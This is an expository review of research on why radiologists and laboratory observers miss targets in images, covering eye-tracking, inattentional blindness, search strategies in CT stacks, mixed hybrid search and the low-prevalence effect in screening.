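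But these figures also show why no limit can be exact. Readers can evidently decide in under a second that something is normal. If they wrongly decide this about a nodule, the scheme counts their decision error as a recognition error. A long look can be misleading too, because the reader may have spent it examining a rib that crosses the nodule. The gorilla in the lung scan shows how much the classification depends on the limit. Radiologists who looked at it but didn't report it spent 547 milliseconds on it on average. A look of that length is a decision error under the half-second limit and a recognition error under the one-second limit. The decision-error label is hard to believe here, because it implies that the radiologist considered the gorilla and judged it normal.

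Researchers must also decide how close a reader's gaze has to come to a nodule to count as being on it. They measure this distance in degrees of visual angle. One degree covers one centimetre on a screen 57 centimetres away. The studies in Van De Luecht and Reed's review used thresholds from one to three degrees. If a reader's gaze came no closer than two degrees to a missed nodule, a laboratory using a one-degree threshold would call the miss a search error, while one using a three-degree threshold would call it a recognition error. The percentages of each type of error are therefore comparable between studies only if the researchers used similar rules.

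### More search errors in CT scans

The 1978 figures come from single flat images. Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, applied the same approach to CT. They inserted 157 artificial nodules, each five millimetres across, at random places in the lungs on 40 scans, and had 13 radiologists search for them. They counted a part of the lung as searched if it lay within 50 pixels, or about three centimetres, of a point where the radiologist had looked. This distance was generous but had a basis in the data, since 990 of the 992 correct detections were of nodules that close to the reader's gaze.

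The radiologists spent an average of three minutes and 16 seconds on a scan and searched 26.7 percent of the lung. Depending on the reader, the searched part contained 86 to 143 of the 157 nodules. The radiologists reported 47 to 82 percent of the nodules they had looked near. In total, each reader found between 47 and 114 nodules.

These numbers give a rough count of each kind of miss for two of the readers. One looked near 100 nodules and reported 47 of them, so 57 of this reader's 110 misses were search errors and 53 were recognition or decision errors. Another looked near 124 and reported 103, so 33 of this reader's 54 misses were search errors and 21 were recognition or decision errors. Search errors accounted for 52 percent of the first reader's misses and 61 percent of the second's, compared with 30 percent in the 1978 study. Rubin and colleagues did not separate recognition errors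 from decision errors, but in an earlier CT study by Drew and colleagues, decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses.

Differences between X-rays and CT scans could plausibly explain the change. On an X-ray, ribs and blood vessels overlap the nodule, so a reader can look straight at it and still be unsure what it is. CT removes most of this overlap, which makes a nodule easier to judge once the reader has found it. But CT also produces hundreds of slices, and readers do not have time to look carefully at all of them. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in their nodules, readers and definitions.

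Readers searched about a quarter of the lung yet looked near most of the nodules, probably because they often noticed a small bright spot away from where they were looking and then turned their eyes to it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* treats the limited search as a sign of expertise, since experts learn which parts of an image they can skip. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Rubin and colleagues had placed the nodules at random.

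Among the 13 readers, those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, with a correlation of 0.62. This does not show that searching more would have helped the others, because good readers may be better at both searching the lung and finding nodules.

### The functional visual field

Rubin and colleagues' three centimetres is an estimate of how far from the point of gaze a radiologist can recognise a nodule. The *functional visual field* is the area around a fixation within which a person can recognise a given target. Its size depends partly on the sharpness of vision, which falls off quickly with distance from the point of gaze. It also depends on *crowding*, the difficulty of recognising an object with others close around it. For example, a letter that is easy to read on its own becomes hard to read at the same distance from the point of gaze when it has a letter on each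 side. Both effects shrink the field for a small target in a cluttered image, so a reader has to fixate closer to a faint nodule than to a large mass to recognise it.

Even for lung nodules, researchers have not agreed on the size of the effective visual field. Kundel and colleagues concluded in a later study that the most effective field had a radius of 3.5 degrees. When Carmody and colleagues showed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, detection fell by half for nodules five degrees from the point of gaze. Van De Luecht and Reed give a radius of five degrees for X-rays but 2.7 degrees for CT.

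The choice of field size matters because area grows with the square of the radius. A researcher who assumes five degrees counts each fixation as covering about 3.4 times as much of the image as one who assumes 2.7 degrees. Published estimates of how much of the lung radiologists cover in CT range from 26.7 to 69 percent, and different definitions alone could explain that range. Comparing coverage between two conditions in the same study is safer because any error in the assumed field affects both.

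Another, more basic problem with coverage figures is that researchers often assume people fully process everything inside the functional visual field. People could recognise a target there, but they may not. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* illustrates this with a clock face on which one number is out of order. A person looking at the centre can read any of the numbers without moving her eyes, but she may not have time to find the wrong one in a single fixation.

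### How many items fit into one fixation

Wolfe and colleagues quantify this limit using the search for a T among Ls. In their example, about 17 letters are close enough to the point where a person is looking for her to identify them without moving her eyes. She looks at that point for 200 to 250 milliseconds, and the number of letters she identifies is that time multiplied by the rate at which she processes letters.

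Researchers estimate that rate by varying the number of letters on the screen and measuring how much longer people take to answer. If each additional letter adds 50 milliseconds, the simplest interpretation is that people process 20 letters a second. Researchers disagree about the proper conversion, partly because someone who finds the T can stop without checking the rest. Wolfe and colleagues consider 20 letters a second plausible for this task and say 40 to 50 is about the highest rate anyone would propose.

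| Letters processed per second | Length of fixation | Letters identified, out of 17 | Chance that the T is one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 ms | 5 | 29% |
| 40 | 200 ms | 8 | 47% |
| 50 | 250 ms | 12 | 71% |

The last column assumes that people choose letters at random. Wolfe and colleagues think the choice is fairly random in this task, apart from a possible bias towards letters near the point of gaze. At the more plausible rate, the person identifies five letters and moves her eyes away without identifying the other twelve. If the T is among those twelve, she has looked close enough to see it but missed it.

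Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people process letters one after another or several at once, but on either view people cannot identify all 17 letters in a quarter of a second. The exact numbers apply only to letters. Nobody has a comparable count for a lung scan, where it is unclear what should count as an item.

People miss far fewer than 71 percent of the Ts in a real search, because they make many fixations and the areas those fixations cover overlap. Suppose that on each of seven fixations a person identifies a new random five of the same 17 letters. The chance that she never identifies the T is (12/17)^7, or about 9 percent. Real searches don't follow these assumptions exactly, but the example shows how someone can look near a target repeatedly and still miss it by bad luck.

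If luck plays this role, someone who misses a target once should often find it the next time. The experiments in *Errors in visual search* support this. Misses were almost completely random when targets were clearly visible, but more consistent when targets had low contrast. A second look or a second reader should therefore help most with clearly visible findings.

### What readers take in without identifying anything

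People don't experience the twelve unidentified letters as blanks. Wolfe and colleagues explain that some visual processes work across the whole field at once and produce a rough statistical summary of the scene. This summary gives people the impression that they have seen everything, but it usually isn't enough to tell whether a particular small object is there.

Experts can learn a lot from this summary. When Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for just 200 milliseconds, the radiologists classified about 70 percent correctly, compared with nearly all of them when they had unlimited time. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds and asked whether each was normal or abnormal. Even at the shortest exposure, which left no time for a deliberate eye movement, the radiologists did better than chance. But when they had to mark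 the most suspicious place on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, however confident they were that the image was abnormal.

In a later experiment, the radiologists also did better than chance with images of the opposite breast, which had no visible tumour, so they had not simply caught sight of the tumour. Brennan and colleagues obtained a similar result with mammograms taken three years before the women developed overt signs of cancer. Experienced readers seem able to pick up something about the overall texture of the tissue. This could help them decide which images need a careful search, but they still have to search, because a surgeon needs to know where the tumour is.

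People are also poor judges of where they have looked. Võ and colleagues had observers study a scene for three seconds, long enough for about twelve fixations, and then click on twelve places they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would look. In a follow-up experiment, Kok and colleagues used a moving window to highlight where observers were looking as they searched, but this barely improved their memory of where they had looked. If radiologists are no better at this, they cannot reliably tell which parts of a scan they have skipped.

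### Searching a stack of slices

A lung nodule four to ten millimetres across takes up at most one ten-thousandth of the volume scanned by CT and appears in only a few slices. To see it, the reader must look in roughly the right place while one of those slices is on the screen.

Drew and colleagues identified two search strategies among 24 radiologists, the same group who were shown the gorilla, as they looked for lung nodules. They divided each slice into quadrants and plotted which quadrant each radiologist looked at while moving through the stack. The radiologists they called *scanners* looked widely across a slice while moving slowly through the stack. Those they called *drillers* kept their eyes in one quadrant while scrolling rapidly through the lung, then moved to another.

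*How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that readers who kept their eyes still while scrolling through lung scans ("drillers") covered more of the lungs and found more nodules than readers who searched across each slice before moving to the next ("scanners"). Keeping the eyes still while scrolling may make it easier to tell nodules from blood vessels.

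The drillers also tended to have more experience with chest CT, which could explain their better results, so this does not establish that scanners should switch to drilling. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* describes another study in which drillers did better, covering more of the liver in only slightly more time. But its most experienced reader, who had 17 years of practice, tended to scan. To settle the question, researchers would have to instruct the same radiologists to drill on some cases and scan on others.

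Not every reader fits one of these types. In breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that produces a stack of slices through the breast, at least one manufacturer teaches radiologists a method that amounts to drilling. Aizenman and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes and found that the readers moved quickly back and forth through the stack but did not keep their gaze in one part of the breast.

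Whichever method readers use, they see most of each slice only in peripheral vision, which makes them especially likely to miss small targets. Lago, Jonnalagada and colleagues (2021), in *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, had people search for small and large targets in single images and in stacks, using both artificial visual noise and computer-generated breast images. Computer programs that used the extra information a stack contains about a target did better with stacks than with single images. People, however, often missed small targets in the stacks, although they easily detected the same targets in single images. They did not have this difficulty with larger targets.

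Lago and colleagues attribute the misses to a combination of three causes: small targets are hard to see away from the point of gaze, people move their eyes too little to make up for this, and they overestimate how much they have explored. Large targets remain visible further from the point of gaze, so people can detect them without looking directly at them. Detection of large targets improved in the 3D search, according to *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the work.

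Instructing people to search longer eliminated 75 percent of the small-target misses, which is the best evidence that they had explored too little. In a related study, *A 2D synthesized image improves the 3D search for foveated visual systems*, Klein, Lago and colleagues gave observers a single flat image computed from the stack to use alongside it. The observers then made fewer search errors, as one would expect if the flat image directed their eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped.

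Most of this evidence comes from simulated images, though UC Santa Barbara also reports that colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reproduced the effect with some radiologists. The disadvantage may also depend on image size. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* reports that people located small targets more efficiently in 3D than in 2D, relative to the best performance the images allowed. Those images filled much less of the visual field than Lago and colleagues' images, which were up to 30 degrees wide. The two findings are compatible if readers risk missing small targets mainly when much of the image is far from where they are looking. A radiologist viewing a full-size breast or chest scan is probably closer to that situation.

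### What a gaze record can prove

Some researchers have looked for eye measurements that reveal more than dwell time. In a 2025 study, DiGirolamo and colleagues had six radiologists and six people without medical training view 18 chest CT scans containing 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59 percent of the nodules on average. But they looked at the missed nodules longer than at comparable normal tissue (228 versus 175 milliseconds), and their pupils were slightly larger while they looked at the nodules. The untrained participants showed no significant difference in either measure. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that radiologists can detect nodules without being conscious of them.

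This summary of the study comes from *Using Eye Tracking to Understand Non-Conscious Detection of Small Lung Nodules* by SR Research, which makes the eye tracker used in the study. The result suggests that some missed nodules affected the radiologists' eye movements, which is evidence against treating every missed nodule as entirely unprocessed. It is weaker evidence that the detection was unconscious. A radiologist might briefly wonder about a spot, decide it isn't worth reporting and forget it, and her eyes would probably linger in the same way. The difference was also only 53 milliseconds, in a group of six.

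In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) examined *microsaccades*, involuntary jumps of less than one degree that the eyes make during a fixation. Six qualified radiologists, 11 residents and nine untrained people searched 148 chest X-rays, each with one nodule. They made more microsaccades per fixation on the nodule than on the rest of the image when they found the nodule, but not when they answered incorrectly.

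Alexander and colleagues present this as evidence that microsaccades improve detection, but recognising a nodule might instead have caused the extra microsaccades. Participants reported a nodule by pressing a button while looking straight at it, so on correct trials they were inspecting something they already believed to be a nodule. The researchers compared fixations of equal length to rule out the simpler explanation that longer fixations leave time for more microsaccades. They could make that comparison only for correct trials because participants seldom looked at the nodules they missed.

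Readers who look more are not always more accurate. In *Inspecting the Retina*, Upadhyaya (2026) tracked the eyes of 37 optometry students and ten experienced optometrists as they judged photographs of the retina. Students who made more fixations were more accurate. Among the optometrists, neither the number of fixations nor the total viewing time correlated significantly with accuracy, although a group of ten is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

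All these studies infer what a person was attending to from where the eyes were pointing, but attention can shift faster than the eyes. In Wolfe and colleagues' account of the gorilla experiment, a radiologist who looks beside the gorilla might select four or five small white spots that could be nodules during that fixation, then move on without selecting the gorilla. The eye tracker would record the same fixation if she had selected the gorilla and failed to recognise it.

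A fixation on a tumour therefore proves that the reader looked at it and could have examined it in sharp detail, but not that she attended to it. A longer fixation makes attention more likely but does not prove it. The absence of a nearby fixation can be stronger evidence, at least for small targets. Only two of the 992 nodules that radiologists found in Rubin and colleagues' study were more than about three centimetres from any point where the reader had looked, so a reader who never looked that close to a small nodule almost certainly did not recognise it.

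## How the thing searched for decides what is noticed

A reader identifies only a few of the items near each point where her eyes rest, so what she notices depends on which items she selects. When she searches for a T among Ls, her selection is close to random. But if she knows the T is red, and some Ls are red and others black, she will attend to red letters and hardly any black ones. Psychologists call this *guidance*. Her *attentional set* is the features and categories she is prepared to select. A set for red saves her from checking the black letters, but it can also stop her from noticing something unexpected that is black.

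### Tracking black shapes or white ones

The basketball film hinted at this effect, because observers who followed the team in black noticed the black gorilla about twice as often as those who followed the team in white. To study it properly, researchers needed an intruder whose shade they could vary. In *How not to be Seen* (2001), Steven Most and colleagues replaced the players with simple black and white shapes that moved around a computer screen and bounced off its edges. Each participant counted the bounces of one colour and ignored the other. On the critical trial, an extra object crossed the screen.

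People who tracked the black shapes noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and people who tracked the white shapes did the reverse. A difference in visibility between the two greys can't explain this, because it would have favoured the same grey in both groups. Making the object more striking helped, but according to Hults and colleagues, only about 70 percent of participants noticed a red cross, although nothing else on the screen was red.

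A person tracking black shapes and ignoring white ones might notice a dark grey object more readily than a light grey one, either because it is closer to black or because it is further from white. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of an unexpected object to the attended and ignored objects*, say that in existing evidence almost the whole effect comes from difference from the ignored objects. When they began their own experiments, it was still unclear whether resemblance to the tracked objects also helps.

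### Sets for meaning

People can also prepare for a category whose members don't look alike. A driver watching for cars doesn't know what colour or shape the next one will be. In *How Meaning Shapes Seeing*, Koivisto and Revonsuo (2007) found that people detected an unexpected item more often when it belonged to the category they were attending to than when it was unrelated, even if it shared no physical features with the attended items. The effect was larger for words than for pictures.

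*Setting sights higher* (Most, 2013) separated meaning from appearance by using a capital E and a block-shaped 3, which are mirror images and so have the same lines and corners. Participants tracked four moving numbers and ignored four moving letters, or the reverse, until an E or a 3 unexpectedly appeared. They were more likely to notice it if it belonged to the category they were tracking. In a second experiment, the unexpected character differed in brightness from the other letters and numbers so that people would be less likely to confuse it with them, and the effect remained.

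Clement, Stothart and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic associations do not modulate the visual awareness of objects*, repeated the test with pictures of animals. Their 421 online participants watched four monkeys and four rabbits move around the screen for 20 seconds and counted how often one species bounced off the edges. On the sixth and last trial, an extra monkey or rabbit crossed the screen. Of those tracking monkeys, 28.6 percent noticed an extra monkey and 14.6 percent an extra rabbit. Of those tracking rabbits, 26.9 percent noticed an extra rabbit and 13.3 percent an extra monkey. People were about twice as likely to notice the extra animal when it belonged to the species they were tracking, but even then more than 70 percent missed it.

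Clement and colleagues then asked whether the set would spread to things associated with the tracked animal. They replaced the extra animal with a banana or a carrot and tested 399 more people. Those tracking monkeys had no advantage in noticing the banana, and those tracking rabbits had none in noticing the carrot. Further experiments with coloured pictures also found no advantage.

People noticed the banana and the carrot more often than they had noticed even a matching animal. The noticing rate was 35.7 percent among those tracking monkeys and 57 percent among those tracking rabbits. A banana looks unlike any animal on the screen, including the ignored ones, so the result fits the idea that difference from the ignored objects matters most. The comparison is rough because it involves two separate experiments.

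A radiologist searching for lung cancer presumably associates it with enlarged lymph nodes and damaged bones. The experiments with bananas and carrots give no reason to think that this association alone will make her notice them. She may still find them because she has learned to check for them, but then they are part of what she is looking for.

### A search for small white spots

The nodules in the lung scan were small, round and white, while the gorilla was large, black and irregular. Wolfe and colleagues argue that the radiologists missed the gorilla partly because their expertise guided them towards spots that could be nodules and away from things that don't look like nodules. They call this *misguidance*.

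If that is right, radiologists should notice a white gorilla, or one closer to the size of a nodule, more often than they noticed the large black one. Hults and colleagues similarly suggest that readers searching for something light may be more likely to notice other light abnormalities than dark ones. Drew and colleagues put only one kind of gorilla in their scans, so their experiment can't test either idea.

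Hults and colleagues cite two clinical cases that fit the prediction. Physicians checking the position of surgical hardware on CT scans missed air inside one patient's skull and another patient's collapsed lung. Metal is bright on a CT scan and air is black, so looking for bright metal could have drawn the physicians' attention away from both problems. But they might equally have looked only at the part of the scan that contained the hardware, and a case report isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

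Radiologists searching for nodules in the chest scan that showed breast cancer missed the abnormal lymph nodes less than half as often as they missed the breast mass. The search target may also explain this difference, since an enlarged lymph node is a rounded lump and looks more like a nodule than a nine-centimetre mass does. But the two findings were in different places, which could explain it too.

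There is also reason to doubt the prediction about the white gorilla. People in the tracking experiments could ignore everything of one colour, but a radiologist searching for nodules must examine and reject blood vessels, which are also white. If people notice an intruder mainly because it differs from what they are rejecting, radiologists might miss a white gorilla more often because it resembles vessels and ribs. Researchers could test this by showing radiologists the same gorilla in different shades and sizes.

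### What happens to an item after the reader selects it

Guidance can explain why a reader never selects an object. The model that Wolfe and colleagues propose in *Normal blindness* also explains how a reader could select an object and still miss it. They illustrate the model with an artificial task in which a person looks at letters and numbers scattered over a mammogram and searches for white 3s and any letter from the second half of the alphabet.

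The person looks at one point and selects perhaps five items near it. Each item might be a white 3, a letter from the second half of the alphabet, or a *distractor*, meaning an item that isn't a target. For each item, she gathers evidence about these possibilities at once and keeps a separate running total for each possibility. The evidence is noisy, so the totals rise unevenly and sometimes fall. When one total reaches its threshold, she has identified the item and can report it as a target or dismiss it as a distractor. Psychologists call this gradual, noisy accumulation a *diffusion process*.

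In a simple version of such a process, the average decision time is the amount of evidence required divided by the rate at which it arrives. People recognise a white 3 quickly because they know exactly what it looks like. They take longer to decide that a letter belongs to the second half of the alphabet, just as they take longer to recognise a red car as a luxury item than as a car. This could be because the broader decision requires more evidence, the evidence arrives more slowly, or both.

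Things that are not on the list have the highest thresholds. Wolfe and colleagues think this is sensible, since a person who needed little evidence for unlikely conclusions would often see things that weren't there, such as the Matterhorn in a letter A because it has a pointed top. But the same caution means a radiologist needs a lot of evidence before she recognises a gorilla in a lung scan or an abnormality she considers very unlikely.

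Sometimes none of the totals reaches its threshold in a reasonable time. Because a person can work on only a few items at once, an item she can't identify would take up space she needs for others. The model therefore gives each item a timer, an idea Wolfe and colleagues took from the psychologists Hawkins and Heathcote. When the time runs out, she drops the item unidentified and selects another. A separate mechanism decides when to stop searching the whole image.

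People presumably adjust the item timer as they work, shortening it when they can and lengthening it when they make too many mistakes. An example with invented numbers shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a person takes 120 milliseconds on average to recognise a specific target and 200 milliseconds to recognise a member of a broad category, and both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds.

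| Time allowed per item | Specific targets dropped | Category targets dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ms | 0.1% | 16% |
| 220 ms | 0.6% | 31% |

Shortening the timer by 20 milliseconds speeds up the search and loses hardly any specific targets, but nearly doubles misses of category targets. If most targets are specific, the person will make few extra errors overall and have little reason to slow down.

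Either slow accumulation of evidence or a high threshold can cause a miss. In *Six ways of failing to see*, Nartker and colleagues argue that both contribute to inattentional blindness, because inattention weakens the evidence and people also apply a strict criterion.

### Looking for pictures and categories at the same time

The item timer was meant to explain errors like those Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill reported in *How did I miss that?* (2017). They wanted a laboratory task that would imitate the problem of incidental findings, because changing how radiologists work just to see whether they miss more would be impractical and unethical. The gorilla experiment didn't serve this purpose, since radiologists are not expected to look for gorillas. Experiments on satisfaction of search didn't either, since an incidental finding may be the only abnormality in the image.

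In a task called *mixed hybrid search*, people memorise a list of targets and then search displays for anything on it. The list contains three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. The pictures represent what the referring doctor asked about, and the categories the less clearly defined findings a radiologist should also report.

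Each of the three experiments had twelve participants. In the first, they had to pass a memory test without errors before searching. Each display then showed 4, 8 or 16 photographs of separate objects, and half the displays contained a target. Participants pressed a key to say whether a target was present, and the computer told them each time whether they were right. Specific pictures and category members appeared equally often, but participants missed 9 percent of the pictures and 27 percent of the category members.

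The second experiment varied how often each kind of target appeared. The third used the ratio thought to be closest to clinical work, four specific pictures for every category member, but allowed up to two targets in a display. Participants had to click on every target they found.

| Experiment | Share of targets that were category members | Specific pictures missed | Category members missed |
|---|---|---|---|
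| First | 50% | 9% | 27% |
| Second | 80% | 17% | 14% |
| Second | 50% | 9% | 23% |
| Second | 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| Third (displays with one target) | 20% | 3.6% | 36.6% |

People missed category members most often when they were rare. Rarity doesn't fully explain this, because people still missed two to three times as many category members as pictures when the two were equally common. The difference disappeared only when category members were four times as common as pictures.

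Mixing the two kinds of target also seems to make the broader ones harder to find. In earlier experiments, people searching only for categories typically missed fewer than 10 percent of targets, even with eight categories to remember. In the first 2017 experiment, people missed more category members in the mixed search than when they searched for only three categories or only six, although the difference from the six-category search narrowly failed Wolfe and colleagues' strict statistical test. The six-category comparison matters more because the lists were equally long. It supports, but not conclusively, the idea that people spend too little time on the other targets when some are easy to recognise.

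In the third experiment, finding a picture did not make people more likely to miss a category member in the same display. They missed about 37 percent of category members whether or not a picture was also present. When a display contained members of two categories, people found both 57 percent of the time, compared with the 42 percent expected if finding one had no connection with finding the other.

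Wolfe and colleagues suggest that finding one category member reminded people to look for another. A simpler possibility is that people searched some displays more carefully than others, which would also make them tend to find both targets or neither. Each person saw only about 18 displays of this kind, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Never selected, or dropped too soon

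In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tested whether people miss category members because they have too much to remember. They shortened the list of targets to one picture and one category, with 20 percent of targets belonging to the category. People still missed 26 percent of the category members, compared with 30 percent when the list contained three pictures and three categories. Reminding them of the categories during the session didn't help either.

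The reminders showed that people could recognise the targets once they were pointed out. Occasionally, a red box appeared around one object, and participants only had to say whether it was a target. With the full list, they missed 2 percent of the marked category members and never mistook a marked distractor for a target.

But the red box also meant that people didn't have to select the target themselves, so this result can't show whether they had selected the targets they missed when searching without it. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe and colleagues say there is no reason to think that people select category members less often than specific pictures, so they conclude that people must have selected many of the missed targets and dropped them before identifying them.

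That assumption is open to question because a person looking for a particular red truck can direct her attention to objects of similar colour and shape, while a person looking for furniture has no single colour or shape to go by. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* uses this contrast to explain why it is easier to look for one's own keys than for anything in a category. Guidance may therefore lead people to select specific pictures more often than category members, in which case they never selected some of the category members they missed.

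People might also give up on the whole display too early. Wolfe and colleagues had this explanation in mind when they designed the task in 2017. They expected people who found the specific pictures quickly to learn to stop searching quickly too, before they had found a harder target. The item timer explanation came later, and the two are compatible.

Nartker and colleagues think people probably look at the category members they miss but fail to identify them, rather than never looking at them. But they recorded only responses and response times, which can't show which explanation is right. Eye tracking could show how many of the missed members people looked at, but not how many they selected for attention.

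### From photographs to scans

Mixed hybrid search has a clear advantage over the gorilla experiments as a model of incidental findings because participants know about every target, just as radiologists know that a scan might contain something other than what the referring doctor asked about. Knowing the targets also allows each person to complete hundreds of trials. But it means that the errors are ordinary search errors and not inattentional blindness in the usual sense, as Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge.

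The task is much less like radiology in other respects. As Nartker and colleagues point out, the specific target is the same photograph every time, while no two nodules look exactly alike. The objects are also separate and easy to recognise, whereas an abnormality may overlap normal tissue or closely resemble it. A missed mask in a display of photographs is almost certainly a failure of search, but a radiologist who misses a faint nodule may have examined it carefully and decided that it was harmless.

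The participants also have different habits and incentives from radiologists. They are not experts, they work through hundreds of displays at a few seconds each, and the experimenter tells them to be fast as well as accurate. These conditions encourage them to spend as little time as possible on each object. A radiologist spends minutes on a scan and has a patient to worry about, although a heavy workload could put her under similar pressure.

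The lists also differ in length. Three categories are easy to memorise, but a chest or abdominal scan could contain a very large number of incidental findings. A radiologist can't keep all of them in mind, so she might miss one because she never thought of it. Mixed hybrid search largely excludes this error by making sure that people know the whole list.

Studies of radiologists give the model mixed support. Radiologists almost never missed the breast mass when they had a list of possible findings to prompt them, whereas people in the laboratory, who had to keep their list in memory, missed about a third of the category members. In the study of abdominal scans, readers did no better on the organ they thought the scan was for than on the other organ. If that organ corresponds to the specific pictures in the laboratory, we would expect a difference.

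Wolfe and colleagues leave open whether the task is a good model, but they suggest a way to check. In their third experiment, people were equally likely to find a category member whether or not a specific picture was present. If radiologists behave the same way, they should report an incidental finding just as often when the scan shows the disease they were asked about as when it doesn't. Researchers could test this by having other radiologists review existing scans for incidental findings and comparing the results with the original reports.

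## Why rare findings and second findings are missed

When a reader finds nothing in an image, she has to decide when to stop looking. Psychologists describe this decision with a *quitting threshold*, the amount of searching she does before concluding that the target is absent. The threshold applies to the whole image, unlike the timer that ends her work on a single item. A low threshold saves time, but she may stop before she reaches the target.

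People give up early even on simple displays. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes experiments by Dukewich and Klein in which people either said whether a target was present or had to locate or identify one that was always there. Extra distractors slowed people less when they only had to say whether a target was present, probably because they gave up on the larger displays before searching them properly.

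In the laboratory, people tend to speed up after a correct answer and slow down after a mistake, so feedback gradually adjusts their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up searching. Radiologists seldom learn promptly that they have missed something. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) tested what sets this threshold without feedback. They tracked participants' eyes and added a target near the point of gaze at a chosen moment, which let them control how long it took to find. The average time to find a target affected how long people searched before giving up, but the variability of that time did not. If quick finds lower the threshold, a reader used to obvious abnormalities may stop too soon to find a subtle one.

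People don't always adjust how long they search to the difficulty of the task, however. Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues, in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting*, had people search for a tilted line among hundreds of others. They estimated the difficulty of each search from how much worse people did when the display lasted only 200 milliseconds. This estimate was unrelated to how long people searched before giving up when they had unlimited time.

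### Rare targets

*Prevalence* is the share of images that contain the target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, varied prevalence in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

| Prevalence | Targets missed | Misses per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
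| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When only 1 percent of displays contain a target, people miss nearly a third of the targets, or about three in every thousand displays. If people search for less time after a correct answer and for longer after a mistake, a long run of correct "absent" answers will make them give up sooner, and the occasional miss will do little to reverse this.

Earlier vigilance research had also found that people miss rare signals, but those signals came and went while the observer kept watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so cancer is rarer there than in any of the three laboratory conditions.

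### Quitting sooner or demanding more evidence

In Wolfe and Van Wert's model, people lower their quitting threshold when targets are rare, so they might stop searching before they reach one. They also need more evidence to call an item a target, so they might examine a target and reject it.

Eye tracking supports both parts of the model. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people often never looked at the rare targets they missed. When they did look at a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it than a common one.

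Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low target prevalence, between 1 and 30 percent, with a prevalence of about half. Low prevalence made people's criterion stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The average change in sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations and could easily have been zero. People were about as good at telling targets from distractors when targets were rare, but were more reluctant to say one was there.

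The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

Their result also can't show how much each threshold contributes. Researchers calculate the criterion from answers about whole displays, and a person who examines fewer items has fewer chances both to find the target and to raise a false alarm. Quitting early can therefore look like a stricter criterion. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to the level of activation an item must reach. If that is right, the effect can occur without earlier quitting.

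Some laboratory misses may be motor errors. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who repeatedly answer "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that key too quickly. People missed fewer rare targets when experimenters let them correct their last answer, but in harder searches they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A radiologist dictating a report has more time to catch a motor error.

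Dewis and colleagues propose that people miss rare targets largely because their minds wander. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with the T in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds were elsewhere. Statistical models with mind wandering but not prevalence as a predictor predicted the misses at least as well as models with both.

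Mind wandering can't be the whole explanation, and Dewis and colleagues don't claim it is. People answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds wandered, so mind wandering doesn't explain the faster quitting. The study also relied on self-reports and tested no professional image readers. Still, it suggests that some of what researchers have treated as a change of threshold is boredom.

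Caruso and colleagues found that low prevalence shifted people's criterion more when experimenters told them after every display whether they were right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. They cite an experiment in which low prevalence made both experts and novices less willing to call a blood cell cancerous when they received feedback, but had no reliable effect when they didn't. Radiologists rarely get immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate how much low prevalence affects them.

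### Cancers slipped into a screening clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. They prepared 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Screening had caught some of the cancers. Others were visible in retrospect on mammograms that a radiologist had called normal a year or two before the diagnosis.

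Over nine months, the researchers added these cases, under fictitious names, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists who had agreed to take part. Each case went to one radiologist, and none reported recognising an added case. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

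The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. They called back 20 percent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. In the clinic, they missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so poor visibility does not explain most of the misses.

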